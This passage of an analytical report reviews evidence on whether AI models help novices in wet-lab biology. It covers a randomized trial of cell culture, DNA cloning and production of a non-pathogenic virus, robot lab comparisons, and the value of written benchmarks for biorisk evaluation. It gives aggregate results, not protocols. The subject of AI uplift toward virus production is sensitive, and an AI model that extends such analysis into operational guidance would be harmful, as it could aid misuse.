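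Feedback again helped. o4-mini did better on the real robot than in the simulator, probably because it did not always check its own code in the simulator. On the robot, a person kept returning the error messages until the program ran. The model usually needed only one correction, but these messages identified the wrong command, which is much more information than an empty gel gives.

### Active Site's trial of novices

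The most direct evidence comes from a randomized trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit. The trial assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. From June to August 2025, they could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, working alone in a fully equipped laboratory without written protocols.

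The models included o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on VCT, and newer models as they came out. Active Site chose the developers partly for their models' scores on VCT, ProtocolQA and cloning questions. The models had no safety classifiers that might have blocked answers. The trial was therefore a fair test of whether models with high troubleshooting scores help novices in the lab.

Three of the five tasks made up the main outcome: growing human cells, cloning DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Scientists judged the products without knowing which group each participant was in. The completion rates come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the intervals and main result come from the trial's paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. A ratio above 1 means the group with AI did better.

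| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Cloning DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

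Every interval includes 1, so none of these comparisons shows that AI helped or did harm. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead.

Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without. The difference was statistically significant, but Active Site made several comparisons and did not adjust for their number. Among all participants, those with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than those without.

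#### A modest benefit at most

The trial was too small to show whether AI had a modest effect. Active Site had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* examines the predictions of experts and skilled forecasters, who had expected 12% and 27% for the two groups. With actual rates near 6%, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

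Active Site therefore combined the data from all five tasks after the trial. In this analysis, participants with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task (interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the probability that AI helped at all was roughly 86%. Participants with AI also got further through the tasks at 21 of 22 recorded stages. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but Active Site chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less confidence than the planned one.

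AI made a much larger difference in a study done entirely on computers. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biology tasks as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The ratios measure different things, because getting an answer right is easier than completing weeks of bench work. Even so, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, reasonably concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work.

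The trial's results also count against the assumption of independence. Participants needed living cells before they could try to produce the virus, so those two results were bound to be linked. But success at cloning was also linked to success with the virus. If the two had been unrelated, about four people would have managed both. At least nine did, because nine completed all three core tasks. Some participants were probably more capable or persistent than others, and those who left early failed several tasks at once.

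#### Bad plans before the bench work

The low success rate in cloning at first seemed to come from difficulty with the hands-on lab work. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials and Active Site judged that 56 of them had requested the right ones, but only 12 people completed the task.

However, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts more closely, and reported in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 participants used the wrong pieces, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked.

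If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. At that rate, workable plans for all 60 would have led to about 25 successes, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. This estimate is optimistic, because people who chose the right plan may also have been better at lab work.

The models were partly responsible for the bad plans because they often gave wrong advice on this step, even though it required only DNA sequences and no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes. Improved written answers could therefore raise the success rate in the lab, but only a new trial can measure by how much.

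It is less clear that wrong advice explains why AI made no difference in this task. Participants without AI also had to choose the pieces and the method, and 18% of them succeeded. The advice may have helped some people and misled others.

### Hands-on skill and equipment

According to Ho and Berg, sceptics object that written tests leave out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. The same objections apply to most earlier trials with people, because participants wrote answers or plans instead of doing the work.

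The laboratory results only partly support the first objection, because they don't fit a simple division between easy thinking and hard handiwork. The trial's designers had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners, since it depends on keeping the cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they are healthy. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and those with AI seem to have done somewhat better. In cloning, where success depended heavily on a sequence analysis that a computer could do, AI brought no measurable gain.

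However, demonstrations did matter. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like, which are hard to describe in text.

OpenAI's cloning work with GPT-5 also shows how much handling matters. OpenAI compared scientists with a robot that could carry out protocols written in plain English. One of GPT-5's early methods beat the standard one by 2.39 times when scientists carried it out and by 2.13 times when the robot did, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as the scientists. That may not matter for an experiment that needs only one colony, but an experiment that barely works could fail.

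The trial can't test the objection about equipment, because Active Site provided the laboratory and the materials. This hardly matters for a biologist with a working laboratory, but the completion rates probably overstate how often someone starting with nothing would finish. Ho and Berg had warned that laboratory trials could overstate success in this way, and that they could also understate it, since eight weeks is short and paid volunteers may give up sooner than someone with a strong motive.

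### Users' questions and trust

A capable model helps only if the user asks the right question and acts on the answer. Suppose a model can give correct advice on 90% of problems, a novice describes 70% of them well enough, and the novice follows good advice 80% of the time. The novice then solves about half of the problems (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.50). A perfect model would raise this only to 56%, while a novice who described every problem well enough and always followed good advice would solve 90% with the original model.

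Novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often scored lower than the models they were using. In Active Site's trial, participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. A photograph of cells or a gel might have revealed a problem that the participant didn't know how to describe.

Neither the amount of text participants exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted whether they succeeded at growing cells. People may ask more when they are stuck, which would hide any benefit of using the models more. But the result does not support the idea that novices just needed to use them more.

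Newer models may depend less on good questions. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 handled poor prompts much better than those from mid-2025. This improvement would raise the 70% in the calculation, which could help a novice more than a higher score on questions written by experts.

Trust is harder to get right, because a user who follows every suggestion also follows the wrong ones. During the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models' mistakes in cloning gave the first group reason to be wary, but to benefit, they still had to tell the good advice from the bad.

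An experienced biologist can do this more easily, so the trial may understate what models offer to professionals. Yet Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, wants work to begin on trials with experts. These are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

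### Written tests in a hierarchy of evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends the use of written tests alongside laboratory trials, which address the real question more directly, by ranking the kinds of evidence about biological risk. Theoretical arguments are the weakest, followed by tests of models, then by trials with people in real laboratories. Actual incidents would be the most conclusive, but people want to assess the risk before one happens.

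This ranking includes tests because they take little time and labor to repeat. A laboratory trial takes so long that the models it studied are out of date by the time the results appear. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, according to METR, and preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year. A tester can run a set of questions on a new model before its release.

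The difference in cost between creating a test and creating a trial is smaller than it may seem. SecureBio puts a test at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a large trial at millions, but METR's figures are $1.9 million for the trial, an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Tests save money mainly when developers use them repeatedly, and they lose some of that value when they become too easy for models within months.

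SecureBio also argues, and Ho and Berg accept, that a low score can help rule out a capability. That no longer works for VCT, but it could still work for a harder task, such as writing a complete cloning plan. A low score is weaker evidence if the testers made little effort to help the model do well, since better tools or instructions might have raised it.

High test scores have been a poor guide to the size of the benefit. The models in the trial did well on the written tests, and experts expected them to more than double the completion rate, but the trial detected no increase. SecureBio points out that a null result can also mislead, because a small trial may be unable to detect a real effect.

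The most promising idea is to connect the two kinds of evidence. SecureBio calls for "correlates of uplift", test scores that predict how much a model will help people in the laboratory. The name comes from vaccine research, where easily measured immune responses can stand in for the results of a clinical trial. Researchers would find out where participants failed, write questions about those points and test every new model on them.

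Many of the failures that Rodriguez and colleagues traced in the notebooks from Active Site's trial came from choosing the wrong DNA or method, which is a planning problem. This suggests starting with a test of complete cloning plans, which comes closer to that problem than a test of virology troubleshooting. The multiple-choice cloning questions used to select the models were too easy to reveal the weakness.

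To find out whether higher scores go with more working experiments, researchers need at least two trials with similar tasks and models of different ability. Active Site's trial provides one, with models from mid-2025. Active Site plans further trials, and METR proposes running one about every six months. Repeating the trial with models from late 2026 would provide the second, and would also show whether correcting the models' cloning advice helps more people finish a clone.
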